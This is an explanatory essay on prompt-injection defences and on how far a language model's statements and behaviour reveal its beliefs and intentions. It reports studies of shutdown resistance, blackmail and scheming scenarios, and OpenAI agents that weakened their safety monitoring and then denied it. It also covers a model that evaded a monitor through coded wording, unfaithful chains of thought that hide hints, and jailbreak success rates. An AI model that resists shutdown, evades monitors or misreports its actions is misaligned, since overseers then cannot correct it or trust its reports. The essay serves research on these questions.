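The principle of least privilege is to give each program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises email has to read messages but not send them. If it has no permission to send, a successful prompt injection can produce a misleading summary but cannot forward private documents. The NCSC's advice follows this principle and treats a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that others can trick into misusing its authority. SecurityBrief UK reports that the agency wants organisations to control which internal systems an AI component can reach and which actions it can trigger.

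These limits have to be in ordinary code outside the model. If the prompt tells the model never to spend more than £100, other text may override that instruction. A payment program can reject any larger sum the user hasn't approved, whatever the model has read, and engineers can inspect, test and patch that program in the usual way.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends this idea by building something like a parameterised query around a language model. One model turns the user's request into a short program before it receives any outside text, and ordinary software then runs the program. When a step involves reading an email or a web page, a second model extracts the information but cannot act on it. The software also tracks where each piece of information came from and checks this before using it in an action. Outside text can therefore supply a value,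 such as a date, but cannot add a step to the program.

The system is modestly less useful than an unprotected one, completing 77% of the tasks in a standard test for AI assistants compared with 84%. It guarantees limits on which actions can occur, but it cannot guarantee that the date in the email is correct. It works better for tasks whose steps are clear from the request than for open-ended ones.

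The practice of layering safeguards also carries over from software security, but how much it helps depends on whether the safeguards miss different attacks. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when the filters fail independently, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment suggests why two networks trained on similar data may well share weaknesses. A fixed limit in ordinary code is more likely than a second network to fail independently of the first.

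Filters can still help a great deal. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic added separate networks that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased computation by about 24% and led the model to refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses one-fortieth of the computing power of a simpler filter used for comparison and refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It reports strong protection against universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests, after testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it. These figures concern jailbreaks on a limited set of especially dangerous subjects, so they do not show how well filters stop prompt injection.

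Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how a defence works. But designers of machine learning defences often tested them only against older attacks, and for images those tests proved misleading. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences for language models and got past all of them.

Tests should also allow the attacker more than one attempt. In one set of prompt-injection tests that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6%, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%, so the model evidently resisted some attacks no matter how often the tester tried. The single-attempt figure still greatly understates the danger from an attacker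 who keeps trying.

How much of this risk is acceptable depends on what the model can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice that systems whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for language models.

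## Folk psychology: taking a language model's statements as reports of its beliefs and reasons

Unlike a web server, a chatbot can be asked why it failed, and it will usually give a fluent answer. On 11 August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users there. When users asked Grok why, it gave at least three contradictory answers, according to Gizmodo (2025). In one, which The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quoted at length, Grok replied that the reason was unclear, but that in posts since deleted it had attributed the suspension to its comments accusing Israel and the United States of genocide. When another user asked whether the suspension had really happened, Grok denied it and called such rumours "likely misinformation", The Daily Beast reported.

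Reporters handled these answers differently. The Hill printed Grok's reply as a statement, then noted that X's press team had not immediately responded. Futurism's *Grok Me This* called one of the explanations plausible but doubted that anyone could pin down the exact reason. PC Gamer thought Grok was parroting the kind of reason people give for a suspension, and quoted Musk as saying that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." The blog AI Weirdness says that people, including journalists, have a habit of asking chatbots to explain or apologise for something and taking the reply seriously. To show how little such replies mean, the blog describes a complaint made to ChatGPT for advising someone to hire a giraffe as chief executive, which ChatGPT had never done.

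Musk was right that Grok didn't know why it had been suspended, and a more capable model wouldn't have known either. The suspension happened after Grok's training, so its parameters could not contain the reason. Grok could have learned the reason only from text in its prompt, such as other people's posts. Without that information, a language model still produces a likely continuation, which can be a made-up explanation because its training text probably includes many suspended users explaining their suspensions.

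### What people assume about a speaker

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and reasons. It includes the assumption that a person has one set of beliefs, expresses them when speaking sincerely, and knows roughly why they acted. This works well because the same beliefs guide what people say and what they do, and others notice when the two don't match. For example, someone who says the bridge is closed will also take the other road.

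Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they act as they do. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who chose among four pairs of stockings without knowing they were identical. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory about it, much as an onlooker would.

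### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Researchers can compare a model's explanation with its internal activity, at least for simple tasks. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, as it added 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. If "near 92" means between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both results.

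When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in its internal activity. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three other models, all mid-sized, represent numbers along a helix and appear to add them by a method like moving the hands of a clock.

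Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave a standard explanation instead of the real cause, but Claude's explanation described a different kind of system, a person doing addition.

This is a single example, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation. In the same research, Claude's written account of how it found the square root of 0.64 was accurate. Its internal activity included the intermediate step it had written, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the tracing found no sign of it.

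### Hints that change an answer

The model explained how it added 36 and 59 only after it had answered, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so it can influence the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

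In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. Like the shoppers, the models were influenced by position but gave other reasons.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young checked whether their reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint.

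The first two columns of figures in the table come from different methods of judging this. One used a Claude model, and the other combined a keyword search with a panel of three other models. The last column comes from a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), which searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges hint (Claude as judge) | Reasoning acknowledges hint (keywords and panel) | Hint in reasoning but not in answer |
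|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | 32.2% |
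| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

With Claude as the judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of all cases. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% when the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

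The final answers mentioned hints much less often than the reasoning did. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's reasoning acknowledged hints most often, but its answers almost never did. None of the 819 answers in which GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint mentioned it. Across all 12 models, 55.4% of cases had a keyword in the reasoning only, and 11.8% had none in either place. Young suggests that training which rewards only the final answer may cause the difference, but did not test this.

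These rates depend heavily on the method. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two ways of judging the same reasoning give rates 30 percentage points apart. The keyword search also counts words such as "consistent" and "evaluation", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier measured a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, about half of Young's figure, and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the difference for DeepSeek-R1 to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

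It is also unclear whether leaving out a hint always makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it does not, and points out that a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. A hint might lead a model to reconsider option C and find an argument that then determines its answer. If the model wrote down the argument but not the hint, its reasoning would be incomplete but not invented. Some answers may also have switched for reasons unrelated to what the hint said, since adding any text to a prompt can change a close decision.

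### Whether a model has one stock of beliefs

A model with a single stock of beliefs should give the same answer to a question in any wording or language. Some evidence supports a shared store of concepts across languages. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. But a model can use the same concepts in two languages and still give different answers, so these results do not show that Claude's factual claims agree across languages.

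Rewording a prompt can expose inconsistencies in what a language model says. When Niu and colleagues edited an old model to change what it said about toothache, the change did not carry over to "tooth pain". Because the researchers caused this inconsistency by altering an old model, it is only weak evidence of how often current models contradict themselves.

Another test compares a model's statements about whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities it assigns to those sentences as text. If both came from the same knowledge, the model's statements should match its own probabilities better than they match other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they did not in an experiment by Song and colleagues.

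Researchers have also tried to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity instead of its statements. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true sentences from false ones using this activity. In 2023 the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested two such methods and found that the probes often failed on negated sentences. A probe that had learned to recognise truth should have classified "Paris is not in France" as well as it did "Paris is in France".

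They also objected to the reasoning behind one method, which needs no labels. It searches for a property whose probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Truth meets this condition, but so does "most people would agree with this", and the method provides no way to tell which it has found. As with selective units, even a probe that did find truth would not show that the model uses it.

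Levinstein and Herrmann rejected the popular argument that a system trained only to predict text cannot have beliefs. They argued that keeping track of what is true may help such a system predict text, and they did not conclude that models have no beliefs.

### Philosophers who attribute beliefs to language agents

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that most leading theories of belief imply that language agents can have beliefs. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with files for its observations, goals and plans. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where one agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans.

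Dispositionalist theories hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent makes good sense of its behaviour. Neither requires a particular internal structure, and the party planner fits both accounts well. Some philosophers also require conscious experience for belief, and on one such view an agent without it would be a borderline case.

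This is a good reason not to dismiss all talk of a model's beliefs, but it gives little support to relying on the model's own reports of them. On both theories, beliefs depend on a whole pattern of behaviour, and statements are only part of it. If an agent said the party was on Friday but invited everyone for Saturday, the invitations would also help determine what it believed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify an agent's beliefs with sentences in its memory file, which a developer can read without asking the agent. A language model on its own has no such file.

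### Stated confidence

People can use a model's stated confidence without deciding whether the model has beliefs. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict fairly well whether they would answer a question correctly.

Chatbots still tend to be overconfident, but Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* recommends asking them how sure they are, because low stated confidence is a good sign that the answer is unreliable. Developers can also correct for consistent overconfidence. If a model gave 200 answers with 90% confidence and 140 were right, they can treat its "90%" as 70%, as long as new questions resemble the old ones.

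### Experiments on introspection

A model can report accurately on itself without introspecting. In one study, a model could tell after writing a sentence how high its sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is) was. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a follow-up in which a different model inferred the temperature just as well from the same text. Other results do suggest that models have some information about themselves that outside observers lack. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

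At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*) tested introspection more directly by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report of that state changed too. The main experiment, from 2025, used 50 concepts.

1. Record the model's activity when someone asks it about a word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference is a direction that represents bread.
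2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. Add the "bread" direction to the model's activity in some runs, and leave the activity alone in others.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before writing the word, and then names it correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best injection layer and strength. In 100 runs without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, which is evidence against the explanation that they simply biased it toward saying yes.

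With these figures, a report that names a concept is much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose that half of all runs contain an injection and that the model denies an injection every time it misses one. A denial then lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%. But even if the true rate of false alarms were 3%, which 100 runs without a false alarm cannot rule out, 87% of the reports that name a concept would be right.

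The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, without explaining the experiment, whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model answered yes in 20% of runs with no injection. Injecting a concept raised this to 42%, but only two of the 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write the word. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey also injected the "bread" direction into the model's activity from before the reply, the model tended to say the word was intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. But the injection also made the model claim an intention that Lindsey had planted.

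### Detecting a change without identifying it

Other researchers have since reproduced the main effect in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on large Qwen and Llama models. With injections at the most favourable layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The guesses bore no clear relation to the injected concept, so the model seems to detect that something is unusual without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice something and then invent the details.

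Even tests of detection need careful controls. With injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the mechanism in Gemma, a 27-billion-parameter open model. Some features promote "no" as the default answer, and an injection activates other features that suppress them. Before fine-tuning, the model reported an injection in about 40% of runs, whether or not one had occurred. Another open model, with checkpoints from each stage of training, learned to tell the difference when developers trained it on preferred and rejected responses. Removing the direction that controls refusal in Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms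 from 0 to 7.3%, so a model's denial may partly reflect training to deny having thoughts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found models that denied an injection in words while their output probabilities reflected it.

The effect does not appear in every model. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' answers identified the altered run no better than chance. But in the two models Ferrara probed, the probe detected the change from the same activity with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. These models had the information, but ordinary training had not taught them to report it. A model fine-tuned to report such changes got all 200 test runs right.

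### How much trust each kind of report has earned

A language model's stated confidence is the self-report we have most reason to trust, because we can compare it with how often the model's answers are right. We need to repeat the comparison for each new model or kind of question.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, what it mentions is some evidence of how it reached the answer, but what it omits is much weaker evidence. A reviewer has good reason to investigate if the reasoning mentions a leaked answer key, but the model may have used one without mentioning it. Young cites an experiment in which models learned to exploit hints for reward and mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests as of November 2026, so users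 of a commercial model often cannot tell how much its reasoning leaves out.

A model's explanation of what it did is at best a hypothesis, which a developer can test by changing the supposed cause and running the model again. There is reason to trust a model's reports of its internal states only in experiments where researchers know the true state and have measured how often the model reports a state that isn't there. The same caution applies to what a model says about its intentions. Its answer about an event outside the model, such as Grok's suspension, is only as reliable as the text it had to work from, so a reporter should ask the company.

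## Folk psychology: reading one character and fixed intentions into a model's behaviour

People infer motives from one another's actions, and use those motives to predict future actions. For example, an employee who secretly deletes a complaint probably has something to hide, and will probably delete the next complaint too. This reasoning works because a person carries the same memories, needs and interests from one situation to the next.

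Inferring character from behaviour can fail even for people when the situation explains the act. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some students knew that the writer had been assigned a side, but they still tended to think that a writer who praised Castro liked him. A prompt can likewise assign a language model a position, and most people who hear about a model's alarming behaviour never see the prompt.

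### Claims of a will to survive

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a London audience about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced. He concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares this story with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers had told the model to promote renewable energy at all costs and said nothing else mattered. They then showed it an email saying that the company no longer shared that goal and was therefore replacing the model. However, Apollo also reported rare cases of scheming without such a forceful instruction.

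The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told a similar story, in which GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be human. Researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had given it the account and a false name. In January 2026 Harari said that AI agents had shown they could acquire the will to survive. These are documented cases of a prominent person making this error.

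When Quanta Magazine asked Hinton about his story, he cited a different source, Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, and argued more generally that an intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that a person sent to fetch coffee does not first make sure that nobody can stop them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the objection more precise by arguing that survival may help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. Hinton's argument therefore needs a further premise about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them, and for an actual model only experiments can supply that premise.

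### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a form of interpretationism, one of the theories of belief that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied to language agents. In what he called the intentional stance, an observer works out what a rational agent in the system's position should believe and want, and predicts that the system will act accordingly. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that people can predict this way as an intentional system. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as including some computers, conscious or not. For example, a chess player who assumes that a program wants to protect its queen can predict many of its moves without seeing any code.

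On Dennett's view, someone can therefore say that a model wants to survive only if this helps to predict what the model does in new situations. One incident is seldom enough to establish that. If a model resists being shut down in the middle of a task, it may want to survive, or it may only be trying to finish the task. Both descriptions predict the resistance, so researchers need situations where they predict different behaviour to find out which is better.

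### A shutdown test and its re-run

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported in 2025 that some models resisted being shut down. The models had to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next request would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did too.

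Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, describes a re-run later that year. They read Gemini's written reasoning and noticed repeated references to the unfinished maths. They suspected that the prompt left it unclear which of two instructions took priority, and varied the instructions to test this. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

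| Situation | Prediction if Gemini wants to survive | Prediction if it is trying to do its task | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task | Resists | Resists | 7% |
| Same, with advance notice that it must comply | Resists | Unclear | 84% |
| Same, with a clear statement that shutdown comes first | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | Resists more | Complies | 100% |
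| Shutdown after the task is finished | Resists | Complies | 100% |

The last three rows are strong evidence against a powerful drive to survive. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these three situations, in 500 runs each. A weak preference for survival could still exist, because it wouldn't show in the behaviour of a model that puts instructions first. Rare failures are also possible, since 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

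The 7% in the first row makes Gemini's original behaviour look worse than it was, because the researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to request another problem. In many of the other runs, it tried to hand in answers early or save work. The clearer instructions gave shutdown priority, but they also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes treated stopping altogether as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may be due to this second change.

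Gemini also seems to have doubted that the shutdown was real. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite advance notice, it considered in its reasoning whether the message was part of the challenge. Google DeepMind compares this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may treat the announcement as another puzzle. A reader objected that the instruction had been clear enough, since someone taking a quiz who has agreed to give up their pen on request would not normally hide it.

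### What the test-makers replied

Palisade published its own follow-up at about the same time. Thorstad summarises the later version by Schlatter and colleagues, which covers 13 models. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered it to 2%.

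Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's wording also worked less well than theirs in their own version of the test. They did not test Grok 4, which still resisted two times in three after an instruction that addressed the conflict directly. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for that result. But Thorstad points out that the result comes from one model on one harmless task, and that the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

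A member of Palisade replied that the two groups mostly agree. Palisade had never claimed to have found a will to survive, and it also thought that something like a drive to complete tasks caused much of the resistance. The groups still disagreed about whether clear instructions always remove that resistance. The member added that researchers can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and with more effort can probably find one that produces it, so readers need to know how long the researchers searched. Palisade had seen the resistance on about its second attempt. If a group instead tried 200 scenarios, each with a 1% chance of producing something alarming, it would have an 87% chance of getting at least one alarming result.

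Readers of the re-run also disagreed about what it means for future models. One argued that the reasoning itself is dangerous, because a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish its task could reason the same way about nearly any task, and the same reasoning could also lead it to other harmful steps that no instruction had forbidden. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a goal that comes from the prompt is much less worrying than one that a model keeps across contexts, because developers can put limits in the prompt as well. The disagreement depends on whether developers will be able to control a model's goals in this way, which the maths test cannot show. A test that creates the conflicting goal by fine-tuning might be more informative, and the same researcher expected it to produce more resistance.

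### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on scheming was repeating the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees and a gorilla, and the public read that apes could talk. According to QOSHE's *Is AI really plotting against us?* (2025), the researchers selected the most impressive anecdotes, interpreted them generously and gave the apes cues without noticing.

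The best-known correction came from researchers who had hoped for a positive result. *Can an ape create a sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) analysed more than 19,000 combinations of signs by a young chimpanzee called Nim. Some signs, such as "more", tended to come in a particular position, and neither memorisation nor habit seemed to explain this. The pattern looked like a simple grammar until the researchers studied videotapes and saw that Nim's teacher had prompted most of his signing. About 39% of his replies repeated all or part of what the teacher had just signed and added nothing, compared with 18% for children at a similar stage. Terrace told Columbia Magazine that the team had been too busy watching the chimp to pay attention to the teacher.

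In a test of a language model, the prompt takes the teacher's place. Summerfield and colleagues had four main complaints:

- Much of the evidence for scheming was anecdotal.
- Many studies had no hypothesis and no control condition.
- Nobody had agreed on what would count as scheming.
- Researchers described the results in terms of beliefs and desires that the evidence did not support.

They also warned of groupthink, since a small circle of people who expected dangerous AI had written most of the studies. They wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously.

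A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised studies accepted much of this, but argued that the need for controls depends on the claim. A study of how often models misbehave needs them, since researchers can get almost any rate by asking for the behaviour. A study of whether a model can carry out a complex deception may need only one clear example. So may a deliberate search for failures, because one failure refutes the claim that a model always behaves well. Anthropic's best-known scenario, in which a model blackmails a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down, came from such a search, and the researcher said its authors had stated this prominently.

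Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, draws the same distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. He adds that confusing the two misdirects research money and effort, which go to whichever threats look most likely. Alarming demonstrations may attract more funding overall, and Mayne suspects this outweighs the misdirected effort. But he thinks they can also damage the field's credibility and make progress harder to measure.

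The comparison is no reason to be too confident in the sceptics either, because some apes did better than Nim's case suggests. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* describes the chimpanzee Sarah, who used coloured tokens as words. When her trainers asked what colour an apple was, she chose the token for red, although her token for "apple" was blue.

### Personality questionnaires

If a model had one fixed character, a personality test should help predict its behaviour, as it does to some extent for people. *The Personality Illusion* (Han et al., 2025) tested this by giving language models standard questionnaires, followed by tasks that measured related behaviour such as risk-taking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Fine-tuning made the models' answers more stable, and traits that go together in people also tended to go together in the models. But the scores did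 not reliably predict what the models did in the tasks. Telling a model to adopt a personality changed its questionnaire answers as intended but had little consistent effect on its behaviour.

The scores also depend on how the test is presented. Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that models gave more socially desirable answers when they were given more of the questions at once, apparently because this made the personality test easier to recognise. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 88th percentile.

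Questionnaires are better at predicting how a model writes than how it behaves in a task. Serapio-García and colleagues found that prompts which changed a large model's questionnaire scores also changed the personality expressed in the social media posts it wrote. Answering a questionnaire and writing a post both involve describing a character in words, so it makes sense that the two agree. An employer who wants to know whether a model will take risks with money should therefore test it on decisions about money.

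### One agent or many characters

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and colleagues suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, and illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person chooses an object before the first question, but a language model may not have chosen anything. If someone reruns the model several times from the same point and asks it to reveal the object, it can name a different object each time, each one consistent with its earlier answers. In the same way, a conversation may leave several characters possible and gradually narrow them down.

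Anthropic's persona selection model, published in 2026, applies this idea to training. In pretraining, a network learns to produce many kinds of character, because its training text contains many kinds of people. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. This character can be quite stable, so a chatbot need not behave like a different person in every conversation.

A single agent with fixed aims should pursue them whatever part it is playing, whereas on the persona account a change of character can change the aims too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini lied, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as a novelist would. When told to stop role-playing after scenarios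 from the same collection, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again. Lies told in such a role are poor evidence that Gemini would deceive its user.

Some roles are harder to end. When a prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

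The two accounts also differ on the effects of training. If a network learns characters, the effect of a training example should depend on what it implies about the person giving the answer. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by training a model on insecure code. As a control, they trained a model on the same code but had the users say they needed it for a computer security class. A helpful teacher might well supply such code, and this model did not become broadly misaligned.

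The persona account has a weakness too, because after any behaviour someone can name a character who would have done it. The account is useful only when it predicts which changes of context or training will matter. It also offers little reassurance about safety. Mitchell told Quanta that a system with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it was only playing a role.

It also doesn't rule out talk of desires. The researcher who replied to Summerfield and colleagues argued that if models play characters, and those characters have beliefs and desires, psychological language is the right way to describe them. The default assistant's desires matter most because people usually deal with that character. This view is reasonable as long as nobody assumes that what is true of one character is true of everything the network can produce.

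### The opposite error

Scientists have also gone wrong by refusing to see minds at all. Asterisk describes how psychologists reacted against overgenerous stories about animals, such as the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' faces. For decades, behaviourists refused to explain animals' behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions, and so they missed a good deal. For example, gibbons seemed unable to use tools because researchers had laid the tools on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly suited to picking things up from a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them easily.

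Language models show some signs of stable preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has preferences that no ranking can describe. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. More capable models produced fewer cycles, and the rate fell below 1% for the largest. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's choices are just noise. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, since the models only answered questions. It also doesn't refute the persona account, because a stable assistant character would have stable preferences.

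In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without being prompted, about how its behaviour during training would affect later models. It appeared to be protecting goals that it took to be its developers'. That motive is less sinister than self-preservation, but Apollo noted that a model with bad goals could protect them by the same reasoning. This unprompted reasoning is more informative than results from the test scenarios that Summerfield and colleagues criticised, which usually supplied both the goal and the threat to it.

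OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. One of the agents then denied having done so. According to ABC News, the company said this might be harmless over-persistence, meaning that the agents had simply pushed too hard to complete their tasks, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The result of the shutdown re-run makes over-persistence a plausible guess, but over-persistence does not explain the false denial as easily, since denying an action afterwards does not help finish a task.

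### Evidence that would justify ascribing an intention

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any thought about what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. All three cause a false belief, but only the poker player clearly intends to deceive.

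We can tell a habit from a plan by changing what the other party believes. If a dog goes on whining in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical, the whining is probably a habit. A poker player, by contrast, will stop bluffing once he knows that his opponent has seen the cards. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a model by changing what the prompt implies the user knows.

Such a test would help with a model that learned to assess loan applications in an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording that happened to earn rewards. Smith and colleagues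 think the habit is more likely, given how narrow the training was, but the summaries alone do not show which explanation is right.

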